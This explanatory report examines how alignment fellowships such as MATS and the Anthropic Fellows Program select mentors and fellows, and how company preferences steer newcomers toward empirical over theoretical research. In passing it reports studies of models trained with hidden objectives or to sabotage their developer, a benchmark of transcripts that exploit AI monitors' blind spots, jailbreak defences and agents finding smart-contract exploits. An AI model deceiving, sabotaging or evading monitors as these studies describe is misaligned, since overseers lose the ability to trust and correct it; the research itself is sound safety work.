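# Alignment mentors employed by AI companies: hiring and the choice of research topics

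## Mentored programs as a way into alignment research

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue the goals people intend. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a funded program in which a senior researcher (a mentor) supervises a newcomer (a fellow) on a research project for a few months. Many mentors work at frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable AI models. The largest independent program is MATS, a nonprofit that operates mainly in Berkeley and London and matches fellows with mentors from many organizations.

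One claim is that this arrangement reduces the share of alignment research that is theoretical or has a distant payoff. The argument is that frontier companies value some kinds of alignment research above others, the mentors they employ pass that preference on to fellows, and fellows who do the preferred work then get jobs in their mentors' organizations. This would affect the whole field because it is small and each cohort is a noticeable part of it.

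Each link can fail while the others hold. A company may have strong preferences that its mentors never impose on anyone, or a mentor may choose a fellow's first project without affecting what the fellow studies three years later. Someone who already wants to run experiments on language models may also apply to a mentor at Anthropic, run those experiments and take a job there. This is selection, because the match existed before the program and would have led to the same place. Mentors steer fellows only when they cause a change in a fellow's topic or career. Hiring records look the same in both cases, so a high hiring rate does not by itself show that mentors influence anybody.

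### Why newcomers depend on mentors

Few universities teach alignment or offer doctoral supervision in it, and few people elsewhere could supervise. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 67 active organizations doing technical AI safety research, with the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff, or nine per organization on average. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,683 people applied for places in the empirical track of its summer 2026 program, nearly three times that number of staff.

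A fellowship also stands in for a credential. Anthropic tells applicants to its own program that they don't need a PhD, prior machine learning experience or published papers, and it reports successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. For newcomers like these, the fellowship project may well be their first alignment research that an employer can read, and the mentor may well be the first established researcher who can vouch for it. They therefore depend on the mentor for more than teaching, since the mentor may also supply their topic and write their reference.

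### What a fellowship consists of

MATS's selection process is fairly typical of these programs. For its winter 2027 program, MATS first asks for a general application with written answers, a short reasoning test and two references. Applicants to the empirical track then take one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill. Those who pass choose among "streams". A stream is one or more mentors with a shared agenda, which is a set of research questions they pursue with common assumptions and methods. The mentors review the applications, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the applicants they want. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide on offers.

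Mentors had a large influence on who received offers from MATS for summer 2026. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first screen and 804 reached the stage of choosing streams. Mentors ranked only 189 of those 804, and 126 people received offers. MATS's central scoring removed more people in total, but mentors passed over more than three quarters of the applicants who reached them.

For the empirical track, MATS's central scoring gave half its weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. It then scaled the research score by how closely an applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted. Direct experience received full credit, adjacent experience 85% and distant experience 60%. This is a sensible way to find people who can be productive within ten weeks. It also means that many fellows had already done work close to their mentor's before they met, so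 a later similarity between their work is weak evidence that the mentor steered the fellow.

The main MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, full time. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet with a research manager, a MATS staff member who tracks progress and helps with obstacles. Fellows and mentors choose projects in ways that vary a good deal by stream. MATS says fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. For winter 2027, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing.

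Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months with continued mentorship and funding, and more than 80% of those who apply get one. Much of the finished research seems to come from this longer period. After its spring 2024 extension, MATS found that 75% of the 36 participants had published results in some form, which could be a conference paper, a forum post or code.

Even with the longest extension, a fellow has about fifteen months in total. A four-year project might yield a partial result in that time, but not the result that would justify it, and the fellow will be looking for a job before anyone knows whether the idea worked.

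### Independent and company-run programs

In the independent design, the program chooses mentors from many employers and the mentors choose fellows. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, described how MATS chooses mentors in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. MATS asks a committee of between 20 and 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organizations to rate everyone who applies to be a mentor, and these ratings mainly determine which topics the program supports. MATS then adds some mentors for breadth, partly because Kidd and his colleagues suspect that the committee is biased.

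For summer 2026, MATS listed Anthropic's Alignment Science team alongside the UK government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofits Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and LawZero. Fellows with and without a company mentor therefore go through the same admissions system and receive the same support in the same months. This makes MATS the better place to look for an effect of company mentors, although the program does not assign fellows to mentors at random.

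In the other design, the company runs the program itself. The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot for which Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people, who would work with its researchers for six months from March 2025 without becoming employees. Anthropic now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025, has shortened the term to four months, and reports that over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full time. Fellows work on empirical questions that fit Anthropic's research priorities. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with the mentor. In a call for its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said fellows would mostly use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public interfaces, and aim for a public output such as a paper.

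OpenAI (2026) has announced a similar program, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset, without access to internal systems. It is especially interested in work that is "empirically grounded".

Companies write their preferences into the terms of these programs, so their influence on what fellows are asked to do can be seen directly. It is less clear what the fellows would have done otherwise. Some would have picked the same topics anyway, some might have gone into theoretical research, and some might never have entered alignment. Only those who would have gone into theoretical research are a loss to it, and we can't tell from an acceptance list how many there are.

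The two designs also overlap. MATS's autumn 2026 program has an "Anthropic Stream", in which Anthropic's mentors share one application and begin with a session of project pitches, much as in the company's own program. The summer cohort's equivalent was a "megastream", in which Anthropic ran the pitch session and researchers from Redwood, OpenAI and other organizations also offered projects. Attendance at an independent program is therefore weak evidence of who supervised someone. People also move between programs. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship with 129 alumni, lists Anthropic's program among the places its fellows went next.

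Other routes include Astra, run by the Berkeley research center Constellation, and the CHAI, PIBBSS and Iliad fellowships. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places all four at the most competitive level, alongside MATS.

### The size of the programs

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had about 60 fellows, and the whole field had roughly 500 technical researchers. By the end of 2025, MATS had supported 446 fellows over four years. It planned 120 places for summer 2026, its largest cohort, with 100 mentors. The most recent count, in the MATS announcement for winter 2027, is 631 alumni. MATS has also increased its programs to three a year, with its first autumn cohort in 2026.

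It is hard to say how large this is relative to the field, because the field's size is uncertain. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. Its author looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn and research output, then made an intuitive guess. Readers objected that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked too low, and the author accepted that they might be. One reader extrapolated from earlier upward revisions and suggested that the true technical total could be 50 to 100% higher. If the missing people are mostly at the companies, the companies' share of the field is larger than the table implies.

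MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Applied to the 446 fellows, that gives about 335 people, or 30% of the estimated 1,100. If the technical field is twice as large as estimated, the share falls to about 20%. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* fits a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical field, or about 125 more full-time workers annually at its present size, and a single MATS summer cohort has 120 places. Not all of those fellows do technical work or stay in the field, and the undercount affects this comparison too. Even so, a program of this size could change the field's mix of topics just by its choice of mentors, even if no mentor changed a fellow's mind.

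### Empirical, theoretical and long-horizon work

In empirical work, researchers run experiments on existing AI models. In one project, Anthropic fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers trained a "student" model on them. The student acquired the preference even though the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. A project like this has a clear result that other people can try to reproduce.

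Theoretical work relies mainly on definitions, proofs and conceptual argument. The standard example is agent foundations, the general study of what an agent is and how it reasons. A summer 2026 stream at MATS tried to clarify the conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI system. Its mentor described an applicant's suitability as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, with coding speed not a factor. Someone excellent at only one could still be an acceptable fit, but a philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or check proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are worth having.

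Long-horizon work is research that researchers expect to be useful only after years. It can be empirical as well as theoretical. For example, some interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, aim to understand everything that a network computes. They run experiments on real models, and the work could take decades. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised around 60 MATS fellows, takes what he calls a pragmatic approach. He picks problems that matter for advanced AI and that researchers can make progress on with today's models. When a simpler method is enough, such as reading and editing a model's written reasoning, he uses it instead of studying the model's internals. Two fellows with the same training could take these different approaches to the same model and expect their work to be useful at very different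 times.

Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked Kidd whether the pragmatic turn had left any room for ambitious work. Kidd thought there was plenty, because future AI systems might compress decades of technical work into a short period and could build on groundwork laid now. This is an argument for slow research, but it assumes that AI systems capable of doing the work will be safe enough to trust with it, which many theorists dispute.

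Counting empirical and theoretical projects can miss a decline in long-horizon work. MATS sorts its technical research into tracks that include empirical and theory. If pragmatic projects replaced every ambitious interpretability project, the numbers of empirical and theoretical projects would stay the same, but much of the field's long-horizon work would disappear. Theoretical work can also deal with actual models. ARC, for example, uses mathematics to explain how neural networks produce their behavior.

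Research is lab-legible if a frontier company's staff can quickly judge how good and how useful it is, usually because its author tested it on current models. This is a working definition, and no established scale measures the property. It depends as much on the reader as on the research, since a proof that baffles one hiring manager may be clear to a colleague with a doctorate in logic. Most lab-legible research is empirical, but some empirical research is hard to judge. A reviewer can easily assess the owl experiment in an afternoon, but may have no idea what a partial map of a network's internals is worth two years into a ten-year project.

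## Which alignment research AI companies do and why

The alignment research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish, and the work they ask outsiders to do, consists mostly of experiments on current AI models and includes very little theory. This suggests that the companies value some kinds of alignment research more than others, a preference that the mentors they employ could pass on.

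### What the companies published from 2022 to 2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the papers on "safe AI development" that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. The term is broader than alignment and covers technical work that makes AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. The researchers searched the companies' websites by hand and ran an automated search of a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept 80 papers and assigned each to one category based on its title and abstract. They took the 11 categories from existing research agendas and expert advice, so a category could be empty. They also predicted how much the companies would work on each category in the following years.

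| Category | What researchers try to do | Papers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human judgments, including where people struggle to judge | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's internal workings | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness | Make models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | No large fall |
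| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Find kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | Little growth |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build faulty models on purpose to study them | 1 | Little growth |
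| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems that interact | 0 | Little growth |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Prevent harm even from a misaligned model | 0 | Some growth |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. Two papers are on safety by design, the category where most theoretical work would belong. It includes agent foundations and attempts to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe.

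*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), missed some relevant papers. The total of 61 papers on IAPS's page for the study comes from a first version, in which faulty code left out relevant ones. The corrected version also has gaps. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, commented under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, that it had missed about half of his company's interpretability research. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had no search term in the title and no link on the company's website, and he declined to add them because that would treat the companies inconsistently. The study did include Anthropic's informal updates on its interpretability work, because Anthropic called them papers on its website.

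Comparisons between the companies are therefore unreliable. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 interpretability papers, but they give the total for all the companies as 17 in one place and 19 in another. The shortage of theory papers is probably real, though. The search could have missed some with unusual titles, but it would have had to miss 17 on safety by design for that category to match interpretability, which it also undercounted.

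### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company gains from each kind of research. Research can improve a company's reputation with customers and potential staff, help it meet current or expected regulations, or make its products more useful.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company with an offensive reply or to give advice that the law prohibits. Debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who is right, also uses human judgment but is much further from practical use. Delaney and colleagues put debate in the same category as RLHF and expected companies to favor the techniques that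 produce benefits sooner. Their reasoning applies to slow empirical work as much as to theory.

Research on safety by design brings a company little benefit until it succeeds. The public pays little attention to it, regulators can't require a breakthrough that nobody has made, and the research is unlikely to improve current products. AI systems that developers could prove safe might also be less capable at first. Theoretical research may be scarce for reasons other than profit, too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had been one of the main proponents of agent foundations, also moved away from that research because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

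Incentives can also discourage companies from doing some experiments, such as those with model organisms. These are AI models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it. News of such a model could alarm people and strengthen the case for regulation. It could also make the company look negligent if one of its products later had the same fault. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to find this research unattractive, though they thought Anthropic might continue because its researchers had pioneered it. They left the values of company staff and leaders out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice between topics.

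### What changed after 2024

Anthropic continued to work on model organisms, and went much further than commercial incentives would suggest. The index of its Alignment Science blog, which runs to July 2026, lists a long series of posts on them. In March 2025, for example, researchers described a model they had trained to have a hidden objective, as a test for auditors. A year later they released 56 models with hidden behaviors for the same purpose.

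Research can be useful to a company without improving its product. For example, a developer that audits its models before release can check whether the audits work by auditing a model with a known fault. In January 2026, Anthropic reported testing its audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company.

Anthropic also published more on control, as Delaney and colleagues had expected. In May 2026 it released a benchmark of transcripts that exploit the blind spots of AI monitoring systems. It has even done some multi-agent research. An April 2026 study found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

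The blog has no posts on agent foundations or on proving that AI systems are safe. Of the 19 posts from January to July 2026, 17 have summaries that describe an experiment, a benchmark or a software tool. The team calls its field machine learning research, so we shouldn't expect much pure mathematics. But the team also mentors MATS fellows, and its idea of alignment research is the one they will encounter.

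Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the company's main group working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, has moved closer to products. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the team now focuses more on "landing things in production". They say they are "fully in the midgame", which suggests they see the change partly as a response to AI progress.

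### How company research differs from university research

Universities don't sell AI models, so a comparison with them might show which preferences are particular to companies. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at six American universities or five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft). They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a company with two of four authors received credit for half a paper.

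The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while most research on ethics and bias came from universities. The companies also published little about what happens after people start using AI products. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with subjects that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

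The gap between universities and companies varies a good deal by subject. Universities published a little over twice as many generative AI papers as the companies overall, but they published 53 on misinformation and the companies published 8. On accuracy, which includes false statements by chatbots and mistakes in computer code, universities published 28 and the companies 24. This fits the idea that usefulness to them affects what companies study, since reducing errors improves a company's product, while studying how the product spreads misinformation may mostly produce evidence for the company's critics.

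Companies don't favor all empirical work. A study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers would be empirical, but a company might not want to publish the results. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives discourage such research. They also blame a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the main source of danger. If that philosophy is the more important cause, a researcher who held it might supervise much the same projects at a nonprofit.

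The comparison can't show whether universities do more theoretical alignment research than companies. Strauss and colleagues describe the companies' research as theoretical because it examines models in isolation from their use, but much of that research is experimental. They had no separate category for mathematical or conceptual theory. For most institutions, they collected only papers with a term such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. Many papers on agent foundations contain no such term, so the search would have missed them.

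### What the companies ask outsiders to study

In January 2025, members of Anthropic's Alignment Science team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which starts by asking what research people can do today that AI developers will find useful for making future systems safe. The suggestions include better ways to measure what models can do, find out what models are "thinking", monitor their behavior and supervise systems smarter than people. The team says the list is incomplete and includes problems it would like others to solve because it lacks the capacity, so the list is a fairly good guide to what the team would value in an outsider's work. The list doesn't include agent foundations. The team explicitly invites theory on only one subject, the governance of many interacting AI agents, where it thinks game theory could help alongside experiments.

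A student with a less intelligent teacher might learn to write answers that get good grades even when the student knows they are wrong, and an AI system smarter than its human supervisors might do the same to them. Researchers can study this problem by experiment as well as in theory, because they can imitate the situation with existing models. In one experiment that Anthropic cites, researchers trained GPT-4 on judgments from the much weaker GPT-2. They could then compare GPT-4's answers with the correct ones to see whether it had copied GPT-2's mistakes or done better.

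An experiment like this produces a score that others can try to beat. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working on the same kind of problem had outperformed human researchers. This result may give companies another reason to prefer measurable problems, because AI agents can try many ideas cheaply if they can reliably tell which ones work.

The fellowships cover similar topics. Anthropic offers its fellows scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and control, model organisms, interpretability, security and model welfare. The program has also expanded beyond safety. The January 2027 cohort has tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems, according to USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school that advertised it to students. OpenAI lists its fellowship's priorities as safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving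 safety methods, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. Google DeepMind's closest equivalent is a 2025 hiring notice for its safety team, where the company gave amplified oversight and mechanistic interpretability as examples of its alignment work.

The companies clearly don't have identical tastes. OpenAI's list includes ethics and privacy, for example, and Anthropic's doesn't. But neither list names agent foundations.

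### What makes research easy for a company to value

The research that companies publish and request can usually be tested on a current model and produce a measurable result within months. The company can often use that result in training or deploying its models.

One Anthropic fellow's project had all of these features. It produced a method for blocking a whole class of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer wants it to refuse, after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic says the work became a key component of its "ASL3" safeguards, which it applies to models that could be more dangerous if misused. A manager could see why this was worth doing without sharing the fellow's views about the future of AI.

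Someone who works out a better definition of agency is in a much worse position. There may be no model to test it on, it may take ten years to find out whether it helps, and no product team is waiting for it. The company's leaders might still think the definition matters, but they would have to trust the few people who can judge it.

The style of work matters too. In its fellowship advertisement, Anthropic describes AI research as "an empirical science" and says it works as one team on a few large-scale efforts rather than on smaller, more specific puzzles. A theorist pursuing their own questions would probably find it hard to fit in, even if their work was very good.

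### Welfare, interpretability and theory inside companies

Companies also support some research that lacks one or more of these features, such as model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account. This research seems unlikely to help sell a product, and it could create awkward obligations for the company. Anthropic nevertheless offers it as a fellowship subject, which suggests that the values of its staff and leaders affect its choice of research. The work is still fairly practical, because Anthropic wants not only a better understanding of the subject but also evaluations and mitigations, which fellows can test on current models.

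Interpretability is a much larger and therefore more important exception. Much of it is long-horizon work, and Delaney and colleagues judged that its economic benefits are indirect. They suggested that good interpretability research helps a company recruit technical staff, or that Anthropic's interest reflects its history and values. Some Anthropic researchers had worked on the subject before the company existed. The program there is still large. Anthropic's research page lists 35 posts by the interpretability team and 51 by the alignment team.

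An interpretability program also produces useful results along the way. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which researchers found where a language model represented concepts such as deception and unsafe code, and could then change the model's behavior by strengthening or weakening those representations. The researchers were still far from being able to tell whether a model was safe, but they had something to publish and a method that others could use. A company can support long-horizon work more easily when it produces results like these every few months, which much theoretical work doesn't do.

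Even so, AI companies do some theoretical work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a Causal Incentives Working Group among Google DeepMind's safety teams. Researchers in this area use mathematical models of cause and effect to work out what an AI agent has an incentive to do. *Discovering Agents*, one of the two safety-by-design papers in the 2024 count, comes from the same line of research and tries to define formally what an agent is. This is close to agent foundations, so a frontier company can evidently support such work.

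Anthropic's theoretical work is closer to its product than a general theory of agents is, so it is fairly easy for the company to value. The company's "persona selection model" is a proposed explanation of why AI assistants behave like people. In this explanation, Claude is something like a character in a story that the AI generates. Anthropic calls the model a theory, and its alignment researchers have an immediate use for it because they also try to design the best persona for Claude.

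### Research the companies keep private

All these counts miss work that the companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues point out that a safety technique may also make a model more capable, in which case publishing it would help competitors. A paper on defenses against jailbreaks could help attackers, so robustness research is especially likely to stay private. Sometimes researchers may not want to spend the time writing a paper.

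Secrecy may also be increasing. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published much less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023. They cite reporting that the company may have held back papers for competitive reasons, and note that it had also taken on more product work. But publications also fell at Microsoft and several of the universities, so secrecy can't explain the whole decline.

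Theory probably makes up an even smaller share of the companies' safety research than of their published papers, because they have strong reasons to withhold a technique that improves or protects a product and little reason to withhold a definition of agency. The fellowship lists have a similar gap, since fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly work without access to internal systems. A mentor at either company may know of problems that matter more to the employer but that a fellow can't work on.

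## How mentors influence what newcomers work on

Before a MATS fellow and mentor choose a project, other decisions have narrowed its possible topics. Advisors have rated the mentor applicants, MATS has decided how many fellows each mentor gets, and the mentor has picked fellows who suit a particular agenda. A frontier company's preferences could affect any of these decisions, sometimes without anyone at the company intending it.

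### Choosing the mentors

MATS describes its system as a "chain of trust". MATS chooses advisors, the advisors help choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. This lets MATS support research that its own staff may not be expert enough to judge.

For the winter 2024–25 program, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have 80 places. MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and formed a committee of the 12 who were available. These advisors came from nonprofits, think tanks, grantmakers and the safety teams of frontier companies. The committee has since grown to the 20 to 40 people Kidd described.

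The advisors scored applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas of expertise, and the median applicant got four scores. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, along with some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse.

With only four scores, a single advisor can matter a lot. If three advisors gave an applicant 7 and the fourth gave 3, the average would drop to 6, and the applicant would get in only as a diversity pick. An advisor at a frontier company might sincerely give a low score to research that the company has no use for. But company staff were probably a minority of the advisors. After some readers complained that they couldn't check the process from group statistics, MATS named ten of the twelve advisors, including Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Most of the others named worked at nonprofits.

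The advisors' fields may have mattered more than their employers. Six of the twelve worked on control or red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), and six worked on some kind of interpretability. Only one worked on agent foundations. Nearly every applicant had at least three scores, so most of the scores for anyone who proposed agent foundations must have come from people in other fields. MATS tried to correct for this by paying special attention to specialists' scores when it chose mentors for neglected areas. For summer 2025 it also added advisors, including Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who study cooperation between AI agents.

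MATS sorted the winter 2024–25 mentors into five tracks. Most of the theoretical research was in the agency track, which covered agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and ways for AI systems to learn what people value.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
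| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

These numbers don't show a consistent preference for the subjects companies favor. Agency applicants were accepted at a rate only slightly below the overall 44%. Interpretability applicants had the lowest acceptance rate, although interpretability is one of the companies' favorite subjects. Oversight, another favorite, was in the track with the highest acceptance rate.

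The ratings don't simply follow the advisors' own fields either. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the committee has usually given governance researchers relatively low ratings, even though many of its members do governance research themselves. He suspects governance research is harder to do well.

Theory may be limited more by the supply of mentors than by the committee's preferences. Only 15 people applied to mentor in agency, compared with 56 in oversight and control, evaluations and interpretability. If frontier companies hire many of the field's senior researchers and give them experimental work, they affect who is available to mentor before advisors score anyone.

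### Allocating places

The advisors also recommended how many fellows each applicant should have. MATS combined these recommendations with the ratings and, for returning mentors, with feedback from research managers and former fellows. Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS offered, so MATS gave places to others and ended up with 77 fellows.

Interpretability regained some of its share at this stage because its mentors got an average of 2.6 fellows each, compared with 1.7 in agency and 1.3 in governance. Agency had 16% of the mentors but 13% of the fellows. A set of experiments may be easier to divide among several people than a difficult proof, but mentors also differ in how many people they want to supervise.

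A few large streams can have a lot of influence. In the winter of 2023–24, Nanda took ten fellows, about one in six of the cohort. Counting only the mentors at frontier companies would not show this.

### Choosing the fellows

MATS lets mentors decide what kind of person they want. Kidd described selecting fellows as a service to mentors, and said MATS prefers that mentors set applicants a task resembling the actual research. MATS can then help the mentor grade the results. In its review of the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reported that some mentors accepted a third of their applicants and others fewer than 3%.

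MATS also hired CodeSignal that winter to test the general programming ability of applicants to experimental streams. Perez, the Anthropic mentor, had suggested it. MATS could afford tests for only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants, and the mentors chose who took them. Of the fellows they accepted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants.

This is a clear case of a company employee influencing admissions beyond his own stream. It doesn't necessarily reflect company preferences, since anyone who runs experiments on language models needs people who can program. Mentors also differed in how much they cared about the test. Two of them took a disproportionate number of the low scorers. One of the two turned down an applicant with a perfect score and later wished for applicants with more programming experience.

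Nanda's selection process also trains people in his way of doing research. In the winter of 2023–24, he accepted 30 people for five weeks of training. For three weeks they watched him do research, heard lectures on interpretability, read papers and discussed questions such as whether the field is useful. They then worked in pairs on a research project for two weeks, and Nanda chose ten people mainly based on those projects. The successful pairs continued their projects in the main program.

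Nanda could influence these projects without assigning them, because the participants chose their topics after three weeks of learning what he considered a good problem, and they knew he would judge the results. For summer 2026 he planned a similar process, with about 32 people in a five-week online phase and about eight in the main program. His applicants also do a 10-hour interpretability task. Kidd said they can investigate whatever they like as long as they find something interesting.

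Mentors also influence people who never become fellows. MATS accepts about 4 to 7% of applicants, and it tells all applicants that the strongest candidates have a research record or skills relevant to their chosen stream. According to Kidd, an applicant to Perez could be in trouble if they didn't understand deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training to hide different goals, while many interpretability mentors would care less. Someone who spends months preparing for a particular mentor may keep working on that mentor's subject after being rejected.

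MATS now does more of the selection itself, but only for empirical work. According to MATS, applicants to the empirical track for winter 2027 who reached the coding assessment had to spend three to five hours on it, while those on the theory track went directly to choosing streams and could reach a theoretical mentor without a programming test. But a mathematician who applies to the empirical track gets little credit for mathematics. In MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 cohort, mathematics counts for a fifth of the technical score, or 7% of the total.

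The same analysis found that 40 of the 108 people who accepted a place got their first choice of stream. Another 26 got their second or third choice, and 24 got their fourth or lower. The other 18 joined a stream they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a ranking. The program is most likely to have changed the research topic of people who got a low choice. Even for them the change could be small, since an applicant might rank five streams that all study similar questions.

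### Choosing the project

MATS surveyed the winter 2023–24 cohort on how much mentors influenced the choice of project. Most commonly, mentors "shaped" their fellows' research. Others assigned topics or gave fellows a list to choose from.

It's hard to tell from this how far fellows moved from what they wanted to do. A mentor can shape a project by turning a vague question into one that a fellow can answer in ten weeks, or by talking the fellow out of theory. The finding also combines company and nonprofit mentors, so it doesn't show that company mentors have more control than others.

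Mentors outside the companies also limit what fellows can work on. A group at New York University told applicants that they could choose one of its projects or propose their own, "assuming it aligns with mentor interest". A fellow with a theoretical question could have faced the same resistance there as at Anthropic.

Mentors have good reasons to keep projects close to their own research. MATS found that 74% of the mentors would otherwise have spent their mentoring time on that research, so a fellow who helps with it makes up for some of the lost time. Mentors also have limited time for unfamiliar subjects. The median fellow communicated with their mentor for two hours a week.

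MATS itself also puts some pressure on fellows' choice of topics. In winter 2023–24, fellows had to write midway research plans that described a risk from AI, explained how the research could reduce it and set out a project to do so. Ten former fellows graded the plans, and the grades occasionally affected who got an extension. MATS based its requirements on the "SMART" criteria for goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). These criteria suit experiments, but a theorist who is still looking for the right question may find it hard to write down a measurable goal, whoever their mentor works for.

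Fellows can still bring their own ideas. Kidd said people have several times joined interpretability streams with their own theoretical approach and then carried it out. He also thinks some mentors are much better than others for people who want to connect theory with experiments, and that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is probably the most important such mentor in MATS's history. A company mentor can therefore also encourage new research directions.

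### Fellowships run by the companies

At MATS, a fellow who doesn't like what company mentors offer can apply to ARC or another nonprofit. Fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program have much less freedom to do this, because Anthropic selects the fellows, provides nearly all the mentors and decides which research areas they cover.

Applicants go through reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic required fluency in Python and looked for people who were "excited to transition into full-time empirical AI safety research". These criteria would probably keep many theorists from applying.

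Fellows can choose freely among the projects that Anthropic's mentors pitch, and these may vary widely from mentor to mentor. But even a list of twenty pitches may include no theoretical work.

When Anthropic announced the program's pilot, it said it had found that outside collaborations could speed up progress on its own safety priorities, and that it wanted a diversity of perspectives. The program's design seems better suited to the first aim, because newcomers can bring different ideas about how to do a project but have less say in which projects exist.

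Fellows can follow the company's research priorities without using its private models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked with Anthropic's interpretability researchers on open-source tools that trace the steps supported models take to produce an answer. Two other fellows, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, tested whether AI agents could exploit flaws in smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain). The agents found exploits worth $4.6 million. Both projects gave the fellows something to publish within a few months.

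Publication is a central aim of the program. Anthropic wanted every fellow in the pilot to be first author or joint first author of a paper. It said in its call for the 2026 cohorts that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers, and in its announcement for the January 2027 cohort that over 65% have published work from the fellowship. The two figures cover different groups, and recent fellows may not have published yet, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily show a decline.

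Some mentors in the program work outside Anthropic. Owain Evans, who runs a separate nonprofit, helped supervise the experiment on subliminal learning. Nobody could tell from the paper's topic alone which mentor had more influence on it.

OpenAI's fellowship is harder to assess because the company's announcement doesn't specify whether fellows or mentors choose the projects. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) describes the fellows' research as independent, and OpenAI has invited applicants from social science and human-computer interaction as well as computer science. The first cohort was due to start in September 2026, so its results can't settle the question yet.

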